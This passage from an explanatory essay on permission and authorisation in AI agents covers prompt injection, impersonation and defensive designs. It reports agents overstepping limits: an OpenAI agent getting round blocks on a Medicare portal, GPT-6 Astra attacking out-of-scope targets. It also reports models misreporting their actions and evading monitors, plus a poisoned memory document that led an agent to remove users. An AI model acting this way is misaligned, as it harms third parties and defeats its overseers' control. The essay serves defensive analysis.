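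The impersonation case is easier to interpret because the model and the false name stayed the same while the available evidence changed. The old channel contained earlier messages from the same account, and the new one did not. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent account ID to the agent's instructions, which would give the model an ID to check against in every channel. So this failure is at least partly the problem of identical messages, and would have occurred even if the model had an excellent concept of ownership.

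Correct refusals need to be interpreted with the same caution. Fake system tags resemble attacks that developers train models to reject, so an agent can refuse them without identifying the sender. Jarvis's two responses to the request for the social security number are consistent with a language model reacting to sensitive words more than to whether the requester is entitled to the number.

Shapira and colleagues also argue that a model fundamentally cannot distinguish instructions from data because both arrive as tokens. The probing studies are evidence against this, since they found signals for source role even in base models. But when the wording of a text is misleading about its source, those signals match the wording instead of the actual source, so the practical conclusion that a model cannot reliably authenticate an instruction still holds.

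### Why average accuracy is not a guarantee

One researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. The agents used the same model and had the same owner, but Doug refused and Mira complied. Someone who wants the file therefore needs only one of them to agree.

Suppose a model judges permission correctly 99 per cent of the time. If every attempt has the same chance of fooling it and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 100 attempts is

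1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

Halving the error rate to 0.5 per cent lowers the probability of at least one failure in 100 attempts only to 39 per cent. To bring that probability down to 1 per cent, the model would have to be right about 99.99 per cent of the time.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If certain wordings always work and all the others always fail, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed one, but anyone who finds a working one can reuse and share it. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one of them succeeded by opening a new channel. Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts. An average over a fixed set of requests is a poor guide to their success, because they choose which requests to send.

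A permission check written in ordinary code can be wrong too, for instance because someone forgot to remove Ana's access when she left payroll. But rewording the request does not change the check's result, and an administrator who finds the mistake can correct it for every later request.

### Misjudging a limit or disregarding it

An agent's scope is the set of systems and actions that its instructions allow. An agent that exceeds its scope may have misjudged the limits, in which case any internal signal for permission was wrong. Or it may have known the limits and ignored them, which would be another case of the knowledge–action gap. Clearer instructions could prevent the first kind of failure but would help much less with the second.

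In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It obtained public and non-public files from the Medicare portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor.

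The Australian government's account supports the view that the agent recognised a prohibition and disregarded it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that blocks on the portal had been "telling the AI agent, 'no'" and that the agent had found a way round them (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But a block can also indicate a fault or a badly formed request, and a model trained to overcome obstacles may represent it only as an obstacle. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", which describes the company's intentions but doesn't show whether the agent recognised a prohibition. To settle the question, investigators would need the agent's reasoning, and ideally its activations, from just before it went round the blocks.

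The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI gave the model a security-testing task in a simulation and switched off the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did.

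Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking suggests that the model treated its authority as uncertain. Taking the reply as approval looks like a mistake about who can grant permission, much like accepting Omar's own message that his access is back.

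AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the scope to specified local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. This looks more like disregard, because the instructions now excluded those targets. However, AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. If it had concluded that nothing was real, it might also have concluded that the limits did not matter.

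According to OpenAI, the prompt in another AISI test listed the networks in scope and named several systems outside it, but did not explain how agents could use their live internet access. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The omission may have contributed, but it cannot fully explain the actions, since most runs of the same challenge involved none.

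In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, every model sometimes attempted an out-of-scope or prohibited action, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The rate was 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI asked the models about these actions afterwards, they described them as wrong less than half the time. A model that calls its action wrong can evidently apply the rule when asked, so it probably did not break the rule out of ignorance. But its later judgement may not match its state when it acted, and the models often failed to admit what they had done.

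OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is less informative. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November. OpenAI's description of the shelved model would fit either a model that often misreads its scope or one that reads it correctly and exceeds it anyway.

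OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This limits the damage a model can do, whether it misjudges the limits of its authorisation or ignores them.

### Keeping the decision outside the model

David C recommends that developers assume anyone whose text reaches the model could get it to use any of its tools, and that they constrain those tools with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. David C adds that the task may be unsuitable for a language model if the remaining risk is too high.

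In the simplest design, the model proposes an action and ordinary code decides whether to carry it out. For example, the model might call a salary tool with the name "Ben". The tool takes the requester's identity from the login session, which nothing in the conversation can change, and checks the access matrix to see whether that person may read Ben's salary. If not, the tool returns an error, and the model cannot disclose the salary because it never enters the model's input.

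Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date, and a rule that is too coarse will block legitimate work. But enforcement doesn't have to reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, as Wang, Wang and colleagues found with their external record of grants. The model still has to identify the right Ben, choose among the permitted actions and decide what to do with the result.

The check also has to run, which it did not in the Instagram case at Meta, and the systems that enforce it have to withstand attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in another AISI test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network with hardened defences in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, nobody was responding to the attack,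 and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result weakens the assumption that a model cannot compromise code that runs outside it, but given these conditions, it does not show that an ordinary office assistant could defeat its permission checks.

**Privileges that drop.** David C also highlights a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. If P(*s*) is the set of actions that source *s* may cause, an agent that has read sources *s*₁ to *s*ₙ may perform only the actions in

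P(s₁) ∩ P(s₂) ∩ … ∩ P(sₙ).

Once an agent has read an email from a stranger, it can do only what the software would let that stranger do. This rule applies to harmless emails too, so it does not require anyone to detect an attack.

The rule would also have limited one of the attacks that Shapira and colleagues describe. A non-owner persuaded Ash to keep a link to a shared "constitution" in its memory, then added new instructions to the document. Ash followed them, removing people from the chat server and trying to shut down other agents. Under the rule, Ash would have lost its owner's privileges each time it read the document, because a non-owner could edit it.

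This restriction makes an assistant less useful, because much of its useful work requires both outside text and access to internal systems. If Ben emails from his personal account about an error in his payslip, an assistant that reads the email can no longer open his salary record. The Record reports that one solution highlighted in David C's post would, as its author acknowledged, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The restriction also depends on the software correctly identifying where each text came from, so a forged sender address could leave the assistant with too many privileges.

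**Separate handling of trusted and untrusted data.** CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to keep more of that useful work. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which cannot use tools, extracts the values the plan needs from untrusted text such as emails. Ordinary code runs the plan, records where each value came from and checks a policy before each action.

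Suppose Ana asks the assistant to find this morning's email about Ben's mortgage and send his salary to the lender named in it. The plan is to find the email, extract the lender's address, look up the salary and send it. A command hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the email. The email can still supply a false address, but the code records that the address came from outside, so its policy can block the message or require Ana to confirm it.

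This design suits tasks that a model can plan in advance. It works poorly for requests such as "read the landlord's notice and do what it asks", where the outside text legitimately determines the steps. If the policy requires Ana to confirm too many actions, she may start approving them without reading. Separation protects the plan, but the second model can still misread an honest email or repeat a false claim from a dishonest one in a summary, so deciding whether to trust the content still takes judgement.

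David C also advises companies to log what the model reads and does, since an attacker will probably need several tries and failed tool calls may reveal the attack early. But a review can come late. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the Australian investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

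### The case for better-trained models

Ordinary code can enforce a rule only if someone has written it down. It can keep salary data from the marketing department, but no access matrix lists every detail about a candidate that a hiring manager doesn't need to know. Confidentiality depends on many judgements about what to share, and someone would have to make them even in a company with perfect access controls. Improvements in a model's own judgement are therefore valuable, and OpenAI reports several.

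OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a larger difference from another OpenAI test, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, that test was run without Astra's usual safeguards and was modelled on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

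AISI's simulated attacks gave the opposite result, with 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol. Both results can be right because the tests covered different situations. OpenAI's test reproduced a failure the company already knew about, while AISI's simulation may have been further from anything Astra's training had covered. AISI considers it an open technical problem to find failures that earlier models have not shown.

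A failure rate of zero is also stronger evidence when it comes from more runs. A model that fails in 1 per cent of runs still has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post that quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, notes that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

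Monitoring may not make up the difference. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI still found Astra less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall. Better training is therefore a reason to leave more of the unwritten rules to the model, but a weak reason to remove a check that code can already perform, because a model that improves on average can still fail in a new situation.

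### The salary assistant under each design

The table applies each design separately to three situations. In the second, Ana has logged in and asked the assistant to summarise her inbox. One of the emails is from an outsider and contains an order to send Ben's salary to an outside address.

| Design | The colleague asks for Ben's salary | The email orders the assistant to send it | Ana asks for it in a channel with ten readers |
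|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model with a login line | Probably refuses | Probably ignores the order | Depends on the model |
| Permission check on the salary tool | Code blocks the request | May succeed, because Ana has access | Depends on the model |
| Privileges that drop | Code blocks the request | Code blocks the order | Depends on who has posted in the channel |
| Separate handling | Needs a login check as well | The email cannot add a step to the plan | Code blocks it if the policy covers recipients |

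If the system relies only on a trained model, its answer to the colleague depends on how well the model distinguishes the login line from a user's imitation and applies the policy. The model could still act on the claim in the other original email, "Payroll has approved this request". A permission check on the salary tool does not use that email, so the claim cannot help the colleague.

The same check does not protect Ana from the outsider. The assistant is working in her session, so its request for Ben's salary carries her authority even if the outsider's text prompted it. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem again, except that the misused access is Ana's rather than the company's. A second check on outgoing messages would stop the salary figure from leaking if it covered every way the assistant can send a message.

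Dropping privileges protects Ana from the order but also blocks some of her legitimate requests. Once the assistant has read the outsider's email, she cannot get Ben's salary in that session, even though she is entitled to it. She would have to start a new session without the email. If the assistant had looked up the figure before it read the email, the software would also need to control the reply, because removing access to the salary file does not remove the figure from the model's input.

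Separate handling lets Ana continue, because the plan for summarising her inbox contains no step that looks up a salary. But it does not protect against the colleague, because the first model writes its plan from the colleague's request, which is trusted input. A company would therefore combine separate handling with the login check.

Messages to the channel are harder to check. Code can compare the channel's ten members with the access matrix and stop the message if any of them isn't allowed to see Ben's salary, but it can't tell whether those with access need the figure for their work. Every check may also pass when Ben's only teammate asks for the team's average salary, even though the teammate can use it to work out Ben's. A rule that withholds averages for small teams would prevent this if someone at the company had thought of it in advance. Otherwise, preventing it depends on whether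 the model infers that the teammate already knows their own salary and can work out Ben's from the average.
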